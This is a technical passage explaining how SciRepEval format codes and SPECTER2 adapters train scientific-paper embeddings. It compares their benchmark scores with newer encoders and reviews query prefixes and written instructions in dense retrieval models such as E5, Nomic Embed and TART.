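Cross-entropy is the same loss that text generators use, the negative logarithm of a probability, applied to the correct label instead of the next token. If the head gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22, and if it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Squared error is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The citation task predicts the logarithm of the citation count, so a prediction of 2 when the true value is 3 has a loss of 1. Because the heads are linear, the encoder can lower these losses only by producing embeddings from which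 a weighted sum predicts the field or the number.

Proximity and search need no head, because the loss applies to distances between embeddings. Each training example is a triplet: a query Q, a paper P⁺ that should be close to it, and a paper P⁻ that should be farther away. In the citation task, Q is also a paper. With d as the straight-line distance, the triplet margin loss is

loss = max(d(Q, P⁺) − d(Q, P⁻) + 1, 0)

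The 1 is the margin. The loss reaches zero only when P⁻ is at least 1 farther from Q than P⁺ is.

Suppose that in the earlier example A cites B but not C. With the original embeddings, d(A, B) is 5 and d(A, C) is 2, so the loss is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. Training would then move B closer to A, C farther away, or both. Dividing y by ten reduces d(A, B) to 0.5. Since 0.5 − 2 + 1 is −0.5, the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the model. If B were 1.5 away, it would already be closer than C, but the loss would still be 0.5 because the gap of 0.5 would be smaller than the margin of 1.

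The margin also stops the encoder from reaching zero loss by giving every paper the same embedding, which would be useless. All distances would then be zero, but the margin would make the loss 1 for every triplet.

The model learns less from a triplet when P⁻ is easy to tell apart from Q, as a random paper on databases is from one on protein folding. Cohan and colleagues therefore also used harder examples, papers that Q does not cite but one of its references does. They made up to five triplets for each query paper, two with a hard P⁻ and three with a random one, and found that this produced better embeddings than using random papers alone.

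### Training the formats together

The four formats share one encoder, so training that improves one can harm another. Training uses a batch of examples to compute each update to the weights. If a batch contained only year predictions, the update might spread the embeddings out by date and make similar papers harder to find.

Singh and colleagues therefore mixed the tasks within each batch. They took the idea from *Muppet* (Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), which trained models on about 50 datasets at once. Each of 64 processors computed a correction to the model for one randomly chosen task, and the average of these corrections was then applied. Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues found that mixing the tasks was important for stable training.

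When a training batch mixes formats, every format in it updates the shared weights, but only inputs that contain a given code update that code's vector. A citation triplet, for instance, doesn't change the [RGN] vector. The shared weights still have to represent everything the formats need, but the codes let the encoder combine that information differently for each format.

Sharing an encoder can also help, because training data for one task can improve performance on others. Romero and colleagues trained separate models for classification, clustering and retrieval, and each scored lower on its own kind of task than one model trained on all three without task labels. Each separate model had less training data, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing tasks would help if the amount of data were equal.

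When Singh and colleagues trained on several tasks without codes or adapters, the model did worse than before the extra training. Their explanation is that a single embedding wasn't expressive enough. Another possible reason is that there were only eight tasks, since Aghajanyan and colleagues found that training on fewer than about 15 datasets could make a model worse. But the number of tasks can't be the whole explanation, because format codes and adapters gave better results with the same eight.

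### What remains after training

After training, the developers discard the heads and keep the encoder. A librarian who wants to sort papers by research method can't use a head for 23 fields of study, but could label a few hundred papers, embed them with [CLF], and train a new linear classifier on the embeddings without changing the encoder's weights. How well this works depends on how much training on fields of study and medical headings has also made other categories easy to separate.

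The benchmark's classification and regression tests both fit a simple model to the training papers' embeddings and then score its predictions for other papers. Researchers still use these tests for encoders without format codes. *SciTBERT* (2026), for example, reports results on 18 of the 24 tasks for models that average all their token vectors into one embedding.

For a proximity task, software embeds the papers with [PRX] and ranks them by their distance from the chosen paper, so the user doesn't need a new model.

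### Why queries and papers take different codes

A search query such as "protein folding" is usually a few words long, but the encoder has to place it near papers on the subject, whose inputs contain a title and an abstract. In the search triplets, Q is therefore a short text with [QRY] in front, while P⁺ and P⁻ are papers with [PRX] in front. The loss moves the query toward relevant papers in the same space that the proximity tasks use.

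In the repaired four-paper example, a good [QRY] embedding for "protein folding" might be (−1, 0.2). It would be 0.2 away from A, 0.3 from B, and about 2 from C and D.

This arrangement lets one index handle both requests for similar papers and typed queries. An index is a data structure that quickly finds the stored vectors nearest to a given one. When a reader asks for papers similar to A, the software looks up A's stored [PRX] embedding and returns the papers whose embeddings are nearest. When a reader types a query, the software embeds it with [QRY] and searches the same index. If papers used a different code as search results, a service that offered both functions would need a second embedding of every paper and a second index.

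The developers kept this division in SPECTER2, a later family of models that uses adapters instead of codes. Ai2 tells users to embed short queries with the query adapter and candidate papers with the proximity adapter. If the query is itself a paper, the proximity adapter embeds both the query and the candidates. The drawback of a shared index is that [PRX] embeddings have to suit both similarity and search, so they can't be fully tailored to either.

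### Three vectors per paper

A paper needs up to three stored embeddings, one each for [CLF], [RGN] and [PRX]. [QRY] doesn't add a fourth, because the software embeds queries as they arrive. Each embedding has 768 numbers, so storing all three takes 2,304.

If each number takes 4 bytes, the storage for a paper's embeddings rises from 3,072 bytes to 9,216. For a collection of 100 million papers, the total rises from about 307 gigabytes to 922. A separate embedding for each of the benchmark's 24 tasks would take about 7,400 gigabytes, and every new task would add another 307 gigabytes. With format codes, a new classification task can reuse the existing [CLF] embeddings.

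Even together, the three SciRepEval embeddings are not unusually large. They take up less space than the longer of OpenAI's embeddings, whose lengths are 1,536 and 3,072 according to openalexpro's *specter2-setup*, a guide to running SPECTER2.

Embedding a paper three times also takes about three times as much computation. The code affects the text's vectors from the first layer on, so the encoder has to process the whole abstract again for each code. Many users can avoid much of this computation and storage. Someone who only wants to find similar papers needs just the [PRX] embedding. Someone who sorts a collection once can discard the [CLF] embeddings afterwards, whereas a search service has to keep its index.

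### A code for the use of a text

Singh and colleagues cite CTRL and UL2 as earlier work with control codes. They say their own codes differ because each one specifies the intended use of an embedding, and because their model does not generate text.

A CTRL code describes the text that follows it, so the model can gradually infer the code from the text. But a format code describes what someone plans to do with the text, and an abstract on protein folding contains little evidence of whether that person wants to classify it or find similar papers. During training, the encoder therefore can't easily replace the code with a guess from the text. [QRY] is an exception, because a three-word query already looks different from an abstract.

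Choosing a format code is also easier than choosing a mode token in UL2, where the best token for a task was hard to predict. A user normally knows whether the next step is to train a classifier, predict a number or measure distances. For uses that fit none of the formats, Ai2 recommends SPECTER2's proximity adapter.

Using the wrong code is harder to notice with a text encoder than with a language model. A reader can see that a horror story is not a product review, but a [CLF] embedding and a [PRX] embedding are both lists of 768 numbers. Software that compares one paper's [CLF] embedding with another's [PRX] embedding will return a distance without an error message. That distance has no reliable meaning, because training compared embeddings across codes only for [QRY] and [PRX].

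## Do format codes beat a single embedding or adapters?

Format codes raise a model's average score on SciRepEval, but the whole gain comes from the eight tasks it was trained on. On held-out tasks, the model with codes scored slightly lower than the model it started from. Adapters did as well as codes on the training tasks and better on the held-out tasks.

Singh and colleagues started with SPECTER2 Base, an encoder trained only on citations, and trained it further in three ways: with one embedding per paper, with format codes, and with an adapter for each format. They also tried averaging the embeddings from the codes and the adapters. The scores below are averages over 24 tasks and five random seeds.

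| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| SPECTER2 Base | 69.1 |
| Eight more tasks, one embedding | 69.0 |
| Eight more tasks, format codes | 70.4 |
| Eight more tasks, adapters | 70.9 |
| Codes and adapters averaged | 71.2 |

Comparing the second and third rows best shows the codes' effect, because both models were trained on the same tasks. Adding codes raised the score by 1.4 points. Without them, the extra training did not improve the average score.

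Singh and colleagues write in their abstract that codes and adapters beat "the existing single-embedding state-of-the-art by over 2 points". The best earlier model was probably SciNCL. Like SPECTER, it learned from citations, but it chose its training examples by their closeness in the citation network. Ai2 lists SciNCL's average as 68.8, which adapters beat by 2.1 points and codes alone by only 1.6.

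### Training tasks and held-out tasks

The next table breaks down the averages. All figures except those in the codes row come from Ai2's release notes for SPECTER2, so the adapter row describes the released model rather than the average of five runs. The last column shows results on MDCR, a separate citation recommendation benchmark.

| Model | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | All tasks | MDCR |
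|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTER | 54.7 | 72.0 | 67.5 | 30.6 |
| SciNCL | 55.6 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 32.6 |
| SciNCL with adapters | 61.9 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| SPECTER2 Base | 56.3 | 73.6 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| SPECTER2 Base with codes | 62.4 | 73.1 | 70.4 | 36.5 |
| SPECTER2 with adapters | 62.3 | 74.1 | 71.1 | 38.4 |

Codes raised the score on training tasks by 6.1 points and lowered it on held-out tasks by 0.5. The averages imply that training tasks make up about a quarter of the overall score, so the codes added about 1.6 points to it on training tasks and lost about 0.4 on held-out tasks. Apart from rounding, this matches the net gain of 1.3.

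The gain on training tasks is still useful. The training data didn't include the test papers for these tasks, so the model did learn to predict the field or citation count of new papers. But anyone who needs those predictions could train a model for them directly. A general-purpose embedding is meant for tasks its developers didn't plan for, such as the librarian's sorting by research method, and the held-out score is the better guide to how well it handles them.

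For format codes, the held-out scores don't support Singh and colleagues' claim that separate embeddings improve generalization. The model with codes scored 73.1, slightly below SciNCL, an older encoder with a single embedding. The evidence for adapters is a little better. They raised the held-out score by 0.5 points on SPECTER2 and 0.4 on SciNCL, so the gains were small but appeared on both encoders.

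The held-out tasks also use the same four formats as the training tasks, so they test new questions within those formats, such as predicting a different number, rather than new ways of using an embedding.

### Recommending citations in 19 fields

MDCR tests whether a model can pick out the papers that a given paper cites, in 19 fields from art to computer science. The scores in the table are mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when the correct papers are nearer the top of the ranking. If the model ranks a paper's two correct citations first and second, the average precision is 1. If it ranks them first and fourth, the average precision is the average of 1/1 and 2/4, or 0.75.

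BM25, a decades-old formula that compares the words in two texts, scored 33.7 on MDCR, higher than both SPECTER and SciNCL. Singh blames the two models' training data, almost 70 percent of which came from computer science and biomedicine. SPECTER2 Base was trained on ten times as many citation examples as SPECTER, spread over 23 fields, and scored 38.0.

Training with codes undid part of this improvement, lowering the score to 36.5. Adapters raised it slightly, to 38.4. Further training with a single embedding also lowered the score below the base model's.

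This is probably because training with codes changes all of the encoder's weights, while adapter training leaves them fixed. Recommending citations is very close to what SPECTER2 Base had already learned from 6 million examples. Training on eight new tasks can overwrite some of that learning if it changes the shared weights, but an adapter only adds to it. Singh and colleagues didn't test this explanation. One test would be to freeze the encoder and train only the codes' vectors, though Petrov and colleagues explained why codes have little power in a frozen model.

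About 23 percent of the papers in MDCR also appear in SPECTER2's training data, but only 0.03 percent of the citation links do. The overlap may help SPECTER2 against older models, but it matters less for the comparison between codes and adapters because both started from the same base model.

### Running a task with the wrong code

Singh and colleagues tested whether the codes matter by running one training task and one held-out task from each format with each of the four codes. If the codes did nothing, all four would work equally well.

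On the classification task from training, the score fell by about a third, from 43.3 with the classification code to 29.4 with the regression code. A weighted sum of the regression embedding's numbers doesn't separate the classes as well. The drop can't be due to a classifier fitted to different embeddings, because the benchmark fits a new one to each set.

On the held-out regression task, the score fell from 22.2 with the right code to between 16.1 and 17.8 with the other three. The score is Kendall's tau times 100, which is the percentage of pairs of papers that the predictions put in the right order minus the percentage they put in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, 22.2 means that about 61 percent of pairs are in the right order, and 16.1 means about 58 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so using the wrong code removed between a fifth and just over a quarter of a fairly small advantage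 over chance.

Singh and colleagues conclude that each format does best with its own code. The one exception is matching papers with suitable reviewers, a held-out proximity task on which the query code scored 45.2 and the proximity code 45.1.

A tie is unsurprising on this task. Search training put [QRY] and [PRX] embeddings into a common space, so these two codes should be the easiest to exchange. The task also barely distinguishes between models. *FLeW* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five embedding models on it, including a large general-purpose one, and all scored between 45.16 and 45.70.

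A wrong format code lowered the score on the classification task by 13.9 points, while using codes at all raised the average score by only 1.4. UL2's mode tokens showed a similar imbalance on news summaries. A model trained with format codes depends on them, so the drop shows how specialized its embeddings have become, not how much better they are than a good single embedding. On the held-out regression task, for example, the right code clearly beat the others, yet codes did not improve the held-out average.

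Choosing the wrong adapter may be less serious. *SemCSE* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) tested SPECTER2 on all four formats, with the proximity adapter and with no adapter. The adapter raised the proximity score from 81.1 to 81.4 but lowered the scores for classification by 0.6 points, search by 0.7 and regression by 0.9. These losses are relative to the base model, not the right adapter, so they aren't directly comparable to the 13.9 points above. But they show that the adapter's output stayed usable for the other formats.

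Brinner and Zarrieß's results also give some reason to doubt Ai2's advice to use the proximity adapter for anything outside the four formats. The base model averaged 65.46 on its own and 65.15 with the proximity adapter. It also did better on its own in three new tests of finding the matching text among 6,000 candidates. In the test that matched titles to abstracts, for example, the correct abstract's average rank was 4.5 with the base model and 5.3 with the proximity adapter, where 1 is perfect. The differences are small, but a user with an unusual task should probably try both.

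### Is it the formats that matter?

Singh and colleagues tested whether it matters which tasks share a code, because a model with four codes might do better than a model with one embedding simply by having more embeddings. They assigned the training tasks to groups at random and compared the result with grouping by format. Grouping by format scored over 2.7 points higher.

That is nearly twice the advantage of codes over a single embedding. If the two figures are comparable, codes with random groups did worse than no codes. A code shared by year prediction and field classification has to serve both purposes with one embedding, which is the problem codes were supposed to solve. Two classification tasks with different codes also help each other less directly.

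Codes and adapters also did better than a single embedding with the same training when Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other encoders, SPECTER and SciNCL, as starting points. According to Ai2's figures, SciNCL with adapters again gained more on training tasks (6.3 points) than on held-out ones (0.4 points). Its MDCR score rose by 2.7 points, compared with 0.4 for SPECTER2. SciNCL's earlier training included few papers outside computer science and biomedicine, so the new training data may have helped it more.

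### The price of a code and of an adapter

Each code adds 768 parameters and each adapter about a million, so four codes add 3,072 parameters to the model and four adapters add about 4 million. Even the adapters' total is less than 4 percent of the encoder's 110 million parameters. Singh and colleagues measured similar running times for the two methods. Embedding storage is also the same, since both methods need a separate embedding of each paper for each format.

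The parameter counts also omit the changes to the encoder that a code requires. The code's vector of 768 numbers works only with an encoder trained to respond to it, and in SciRepEval this training updated all 110 million weights. Someone who also wants to keep the original encoder must store a second complete model. Adapters leave the original encoder unchanged and add one small file per format.

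This difference matters most when developers want to add a format later. Suppose a company has stored [PRX] embeddings of 100 million papers and now wants a new format for clustering papers. If it adds a code, it would normally retrain the whole encoder, which would also change the [PRX] embeddings. It would then have to re-embed all 100 million papers or keep the old encoder to embed new queries. If it adds an adapter instead, the base model and the proximity adapter don't change, so the stored embeddings remain valid.

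Codes have an advantage when requests for different formats arrive together. A server can process one paper for classification and another for search in the same batch, because the formats differ only in the first token. Adapters make this awkward, as Park and colleagues pointed out. But most users of paper embeddings process a whole collection for one purpose at a time, so they rarely need to switch formats.

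Adapters also need extra software. To run SPECTER2 as intended, users have to install an adapter library and activate the right adapter before embedding, while a code only requires a different first token. Ai2 had to revise its instructions in December 2023 after an update to the library.

### Why the released models use adapters

Ai2 released SPECTER2 as a base model with four adapters, one each for classification, regression, proximity and short search queries. In the announcement, Singh presents adapters as the solution to the limits of a single embedding and doesn't discuss codes.

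The test results are enough to justify choosing adapters. The released adapters and codes scored almost the same on training tasks, at 62.3 and 62.4, but adapters led by one point on held-out tasks and by 1.9 points on MDCR. Averaging the adapter and code embeddings gave the best overall score, 71.2, which is 0.3 points above adapters alone, but it requires running two models on every paper.

Many users apparently wanted just one embedding. The name "specter2" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face originally referred to the base model. In August 2023, Ai2 gave that name to the proximity adapter because of how people were using the models, and renamed the base model "specter2_base". Results for "SPECTER2" can therefore come from different embeddings, depending on when and how someone loaded the model.

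### SPECTER2 against newer encoders

SPECTER2 is still widely used. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) calls it the "de facto academic embedding", although it does not appear on MTEB, the best-known leaderboard for general-purpose embeddings.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers choose different SciRepEval tasks and average them differently. The next table shows how much the scores vary for SPECTER2 without adapters.

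| Source | Tasks | Classification | Regression | Proximity | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | 24 | – | – | – | – | 69.1 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | 24 | 67.0 | 27.8 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| Dou and colleagues | 19 | 68.7 | 26.5 | 72.8 | 78.4 | 60.2 |
| *SciTBERT* | 18 | 63.5 | 27.7 | 77.4 | – | – |

Dou and colleagues don't specify which version of SPECTER2 they tested. Their search score of 78.42 matches the one Brinner and Zarrieß report for the base model, so they probably used the base model. In *SciTBERT*, Gebhart and Funk averaged all of SPECTER2's token vectors, although the model learned to put its embedding in the first one. This may have lowered its scores.

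The averages in the table differ by up to 9 points for essentially the same model, while good models usually differ by about 1 point, so only comparisons within one paper are informative.

Within each paper, newer encoders of similar size score slightly higher. Brinner and Zarrieß trained SemCSE on summaries written by a language model instead of on citations, and it places two summaries of the same abstract close together. SemCSE scored 65.76 and SPECTER2 Base scored 65.46. SemCSE was better at classification (69.5 against 67.0) but slightly worse at regression and proximity.

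FLeW, a model by Dou and colleagues, also gives each paper several embeddings. They argue that fixed formats overlook differences between tasks of the same format. FLeW uses three encoders, one each for citations to a paper's background, methods and results. The final embedding is a weighted sum of their outputs, with weights chosen for each task. Someone who wants papers with similar methods, for example, can give the methods embedding more weight.

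To choose the weights, Dou and colleagues try combinations on a small set of examples and keep the best one, so a new task requires no more encoder training. Software can compute the new task's embeddings from the three already stored for each paper. But every paper first has to pass through three complete encoders.

FLeW scored 60.81 against SPECTER2's 60.21, and was the best of six models on 13 of 19 tasks. It had an advantage because it adjusted its weights to each task, while the other models used one embedding for all tasks. On MDCR, its lead was larger in the natural sciences, with 43.5 against 39.9 in biology and 43.0 against 39.7 in chemistry. The two were almost level in art and business, and SPECTER2 was slightly ahead in some other fields, such as philosophy. Dou and colleagues suggest that abstracts in the humanities divide less clearly into background, methods and results.

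The SciTBERT encoders from October 2026 are designed for historical research, so each one was trained only on texts published up to a certain year. The 2024 version with citation training beat SPECTER2 by 0.5 points on classification, 0.3 on regression and 2.0 on proximity. SciNCL, from 2022, did better than both on classification and proximity, so a newer model is not always the better choice for a particular format.

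### Large general-purpose models

In 2023, Singh found that several general-purpose embedding models scored lower than SPECTER2 on SciRepEval. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 came closest, and running it on the benchmark cost about $200.

Later comparisons with SPECTER2 gave mixed results. Dou and colleagues found that SFR-Embedding-2_R, which led MTEB in June 2024, averaged 56.1, about 4 points below SPECTER2. But in Brinner and Zarrieß's tests, Nvidia's NV-Embed-v2 came first with 66.19. Its lead over SPECTER2 Base came from search, where it scored 82.8 against 78.4, and from regression. NV-Embed-v2 has 7.9 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as SPECTER2 Base.

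The highest recent score comes from a small model with a single embedding. Hugging Face's *SciEmbed-FULL* model card reports an unweighted average of 66.85 across the four formats for an encoder with 149 million parameters, trained on the sentences in which papers cite one another. The same average, calculated from Brinner and Zarrieß's results, is 64.9 for NV-Embed-v2 and 63.6 for SPECTER2 Base.

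Most of SciEmbed's lead comes from its classification score of 75.6, about 6 points above the best in Brinner and Zarrieß's table. That gap may partly reflect different tasks or settings. On average across the other three formats, SciEmbed scores slightly below NV-Embed-v2 and about 1.5 points above SPECTER2 Base.

None of these newer comparisons tests SPECTER2 with the right adapter for each format. Brinner and Zarrieß left out task-specific adapters and prompts in order to compare general embeddings. In Ai2's own tests, the adapters added 2 points to the base model's average. A similar gain in Brinner and Zarrieß's tests would put SPECTER2 at about 67.5, ahead of every other model in their table. But three quarters of the gain in Ai2's tests came from tasks the adapters had trained on, and the newer models had no such training. The remaining half point, from held-out tasks, would not settle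 which model is best.

For many users, these differences are too small to matter. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) compares SPECTER2 with two general-purpose models, Qwen3 and Nomic, on whether they place papers on related subjects close together. The three performed almost equally well, so the physicists chose SPECTER2 for practical reasons and because it was trained on scientific papers. Their system uses the proximity adapter for papers and the query adapter for short questions.

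## How do search models use prefixes and written instructions?

Searching papers with SPECTER2 is an example of dense retrieval. In dense retrieval, a model embeds queries and documents separately, and software ranks the documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Most general-purpose search models also use some kind of code, but their developers add the task description to the query and usually keep the documents the same for every task.

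### Why the task goes on the query

A cross-encoder reads the query and the document together, so it can judge relevance more accurately. But it has to process every document again for each new query, which is far too slow for a large collection. Dense retrieval avoids this by embedding the documents once, before anyone searches.

Putting a task code on the query adds only a few tokens to a short text, but putting a different code on the passages for each task means embedding the whole collection once per task. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-View Document Representation Learning for Open-Domain Dense Retrieval*, found that a standard dense retriever took 2.5 milliseconds to embed a passage. At that speed, the 36 million Wikipedia passages that Maillard, Karpukhin and colleagues (2021) searched in *Multi-task Retrieval for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks* would take 25 hours to embed.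 Embedding them with a different code for each of eight tasks would take 200 hours and produce eight indexes.

Training usually minimizes a contrastive loss. For a query q, a relevant document d⁺ and several irrelevant documents d⁻, it is

loss = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, d⁻)/τ)) ]

Here s is the similarity of two embeddings, and τ, the temperature, sets how much small differences count. Suppose τ is 0.01, the relevant document has a similarity of 0.80 and a single irrelevant one has 0.78. Dividing the difference of 0.02 by τ gives 2, so the relevant document gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Many of the irrelevant documents are the right answers to other queries in the same batch. Developers also add "hard negatives", like the harder examples in SPECTER's training.

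Adding a control code to the query changes only the query's embedding, since the document embeddings stay fixed. *Task-aware Retrieval with Instructions* (Asai, Schick and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a search for "implementing batch normalization in Python". The user may want an explanation, a similar question or the code itself. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, for subject, explanation and code. A tutorial has the embedding (1, 1, 0) and a code snippet has (1, 0, 1). The plain query (1, 0, 0) has a dot product of 1 with both. If a request for code changes the query to (1, 0, 1), the tutorial still scores 1 but the snippet scores 2.

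This works only because the document embeddings record which text is code. If both documents had the embedding (1, 0, 0), no change to the query could separate them. A new instruction can therefore use any distinction already in the index, but it can't add one.

### Viewer tokens: several vectors for one document

A passage can answer several unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage about the iPod that covers both airline seats with iPod connections and the audio formats the device plays. A single embedding of that passage has to be close to questions about either topic.

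Zhang and colleagues put eight "viewer" tokens in front of each passage and use the final vector at each token as a separate embedding. The tokens start as random vectors, and nobody assigns them a meaning. Users choose between control codes, but all eight viewer tokens go in front of every passage, so the model still processes each passage only once.

A query has a single embedding, and its score for a passage is the highest of its dot products with the passage's eight embeddings. Because the score is a maximum, the software can put all the vectors in an ordinary index and look for the nearest one. Methods that add up or average the scores need an extra ranking step.

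The contrastive loss alone doesn't stop all the viewers from producing the same vector. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in ME-BERT, an earlier method that uses the vectors of a document's first few tokens. They counted how many different vectors the questions about one passage matched, giving less weight to rarely matched ones. ME-BERT scored 1.02, so in effect it had one vector per passage. The viewer model scored 3.19, on passages with an average of 4.8 questions each.

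To keep the viewers apart, Zhang and colleagues added a second loss that compares the viewers of the correct passage with one another:

local loss = −log [ exp(best score/τ) / Σ exp(score of each viewer/τ) ]

If all eight viewers have the same score, this loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. It falls as the best viewer's score rises relative to the others.

They also lowered the temperature during training, from 1 to 0.3 over about 12 of the 40 passes through the data. If two viewers score 2 and 1, their shares in the formula are 73 and 27 percent at a temperature of 1, but 97 and 3 percent at 0.3. The high starting temperature lets every viewer learn before the model settles on a few.

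A retriever with one vector per passage returned a correct passage in its top five results for 66.2 percent of questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Using eight viewers raised this to 75.5 percent, while using twelve gave 74.8 percent. Without the local loss and the falling temperature, eight viewers still reached 72.8 percent, so most of the gain came from having several vectors. Splitting the passages into sentences and embedding each separately gave only 62.1 percent, probably because a sentence loses its context.

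The benefit of viewers depends on how many questions each passage answers. With stronger training for both models, viewers added 3.2 points on SQuAD, where each passage answers 2.7 questions on average. They added less than one point on two datasets where the average was 1.5 or lower. Viewers also make the index eight times as large and increase search time from 10 to 25 milliseconds.

### Task markers on the query

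Maillard and colleagues tested a code that indicates what the user wants, unlike viewer tokens, which provide more ways to match a document. They trained one retriever on eight datasets in five classes, including question answering, fact checking and slot filling (looking up a property of a named thing). In one version, each query started with a marker for its class. The passages had no marker, so every task could search the same index.

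The scores below are R-precision. If a query has R relevant pages, this is the percentage of the top R results that are relevant.

| Query encoder | Fact checking (FEVER) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no marker | 76.4 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| Shared, with marker | 75.8 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| A separate encoder for each class | 73.5 | 61.1 | 64.2 |

The marker helped on one dataset and hurt on two, and the average didn't change. Maillard and colleagues preferred the version without markers because it is simpler. As with domain tags in translation, the marker is probably redundant because the text already shows which task it belongs to. A claim to check doesn't look like a question, and a slot-filling query, such as "Piner Creek" followed by a separator and "mouth of the watercourse", doesn't look like either.

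Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multitask Retrieval by Promoting Task Specialization*, got a better result on the same eight datasets. They replaced BERT, the encoder Maillard and colleagues used, with T5, which had already been trained on tasks with prefixes. Their model averaged 70.6 without markers, 71.9 with the five class markers and 72.7 with the dataset's name in front of each query. Two slot-filling datasets accounted for more than 60 percent of the gain from dataset names. On one, the score rose from 86.0 to 92.2.

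Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to T5's earlier training with prefixes. That is plausible, but the two retrievers also differed in other ways, such as how their developers chose hard negatives. On a second benchmark of four datasets, each with its own collection to search, the names didn't help. The model found 80.3 percent of the relevant documents with them and 80.7 percent without.

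A dataset's name is also an awkward code for anyone else to use. Someone with a new kind of question would have to guess whether it is more like Natural Questions or HotpotQA, much as UL2's users had to guess which gap-filling exercise was most like their task.

### Fixed prefixes

The prefixes in E5, a family of embedding models from Microsoft, are easier to choose because they name a text's role. E5 uses one encoder for all texts and puts "query:" before queries and "passage:" before the texts to search (Wang, Yang and colleagues, *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, 2022).

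Without prefixes, a shared encoder gives identical texts identical embeddings. A copy of the question in the collection therefore has a cosine similarity of 1 with the question, the highest possible value, and always ranks at least as high as the answer. Close paraphrases tend to rank high for the same reason. With different prefixes for queries and documents, the question and its copy can have different embeddings, so the answer can rank first. Wang and colleagues report that using different prefixes matters for some retrieval tasks where the collection contains paraphrases of the query.

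Even in E5's training data, it is not always clear which text in a pair is the query. When one paper cites another, either could be, so the developers assigned the prefixes to such pairs at random. For uses other than search, such as clustering or measuring similarity, they put "query:" in front of every text by default. The prefixes let a user mark a text as a query or as a text to be searched, but not describe the purpose of the search.

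*Nomic Embed* (Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues, 2024) uses four prefixes because similarity and search can require different results. For "What is the capital of France?", a similarity task should favor a rephrasing of the question, while a search should favor the answer.

For search, the Nomic prefixes are "search_query" and "search_document". When both texts play the same role, they take the same prefix. "Clustering" is for grouping texts by subject, such as the titles and abstracts of papers. "Classification" also covers rephrased sentences, though its name doesn't suggest this. Even with only four prefixes, it can be unclear which one to use. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) tested the model on sentence similarity without a prefix.

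Using the last two prefixes loses the advantage of a single index. A library that wants to both search and cluster its collection must embed every document twice, as with SciRepEval's format codes. Changing what a search looks for doesn't require new document embeddings, but the Nomic prefixes support only one kind of search.

### Written instructions

Asai and colleagues used written instructions instead of a fixed list of prefixes. The instructions specify how the result should relate to the query, where it should come from and how long it should be, as in "Retrieve a paragraph from an argument website that argues against the following argument." E5 and Nomic have no prefix for requesting a counterargument, and a model that looks for similar texts may return arguments that agree with the query.

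The researchers trained their retriever, TART, on 37 datasets with more than 5 million examples. Many of these datasets were not originally made for search. In a summarization dataset, for instance, the full text became the query and the summary became the document to find. The researchers wrote an average of 3.5 instructions for each dataset, so the model trained on different wordings of the same task.

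A model can do well without using the instruction if the data counts every document on the right subject as correct. Asai and colleagues therefore added negatives, which are incorrect documents, that match the query but not the instruction. They found them by searching another task's collection for documents on the same subject as the query. For example, if the instruction asks for an informative reply in a conversation about armadillos, an encyclopedia paragraph about armadillos is wrong, and the model can determine this only from the instruction.

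TART has two versions. TART-dual is a dense retriever with 110 million parameters that embeds the instruction and query together, and each document separately. TART-full is a cross-encoder with 1.5 billion parameters that reads the instruction, query and document together. It is too slow to run on a whole collection, so it reranks the 100 best results from another retriever.

Asai and colleagues tested TART-full and TART-dual on nine datasets from BEIR, a search benchmark, that they hadn't used in training. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. TART-full averaged 44.8 in its best version, compared with 41.3 for a smaller reranker without instructions. TART-dual averaged 37.4, slightly below the 38.0 of Contriever, the retriever it was trained from. It scored higher than Contriever on six datasets, rising from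 44.6 to 48.9 on finding counterarguments, but fell from 23.7 to 13.8 on one about climate claims. Asai and colleagues suspect that such a small model, which can't compare the query with the document directly, has too little capacity to follow instructions well.

Ordinary benchmarks may understate the value of instructions because each task has its own collection. For example, a search doesn't need an instruction to return code if the collection contains only Python code. Asai and colleagues therefore combined the collections from six tasks with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, making a pool of about 3.7 million documents. The averages in the table are calculated from the six task scores because the paper's printed averages for TART-dual (60.5 and 53.6) are too low to match those scores.

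| Model | Separate collections | Pooled collection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 63.9 | 54.7 | 9.2 |
| Contriever with a reranker | 65.6 | 50.9 | 14.7 |
| TART-dual | 62.7 | 57.4 | 5.3 |
| TART-full (T0 version) | 67.5 | 59.0 | 8.5 |

The reranker without instructions lost the most, mainly on the task of finding a duplicate of a question, where its score fell from 96.6 to 47.4 in the pool. It was trained on question-answering data, so it ranked documents that looked like answers higher. On the same task in the pool, TART-full scored 90.5 and TART-dual scored 95.3.

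Both TART models still lost points, especially on the task of finding Wikipedia sentences that answer a question, where TART-full fell from 82.1 to 52.5. Some of the added Wikipedia passages probably also answer those questions but count as wrong, so the drop may exaggerate the failure.

When Asai and colleagues trained TART-full without the instruction-breaking negatives, it did about as well on BEIR as with them, but worse in the pool. As with control codes, the model evidently needed examples it couldn't get right from the text alone.

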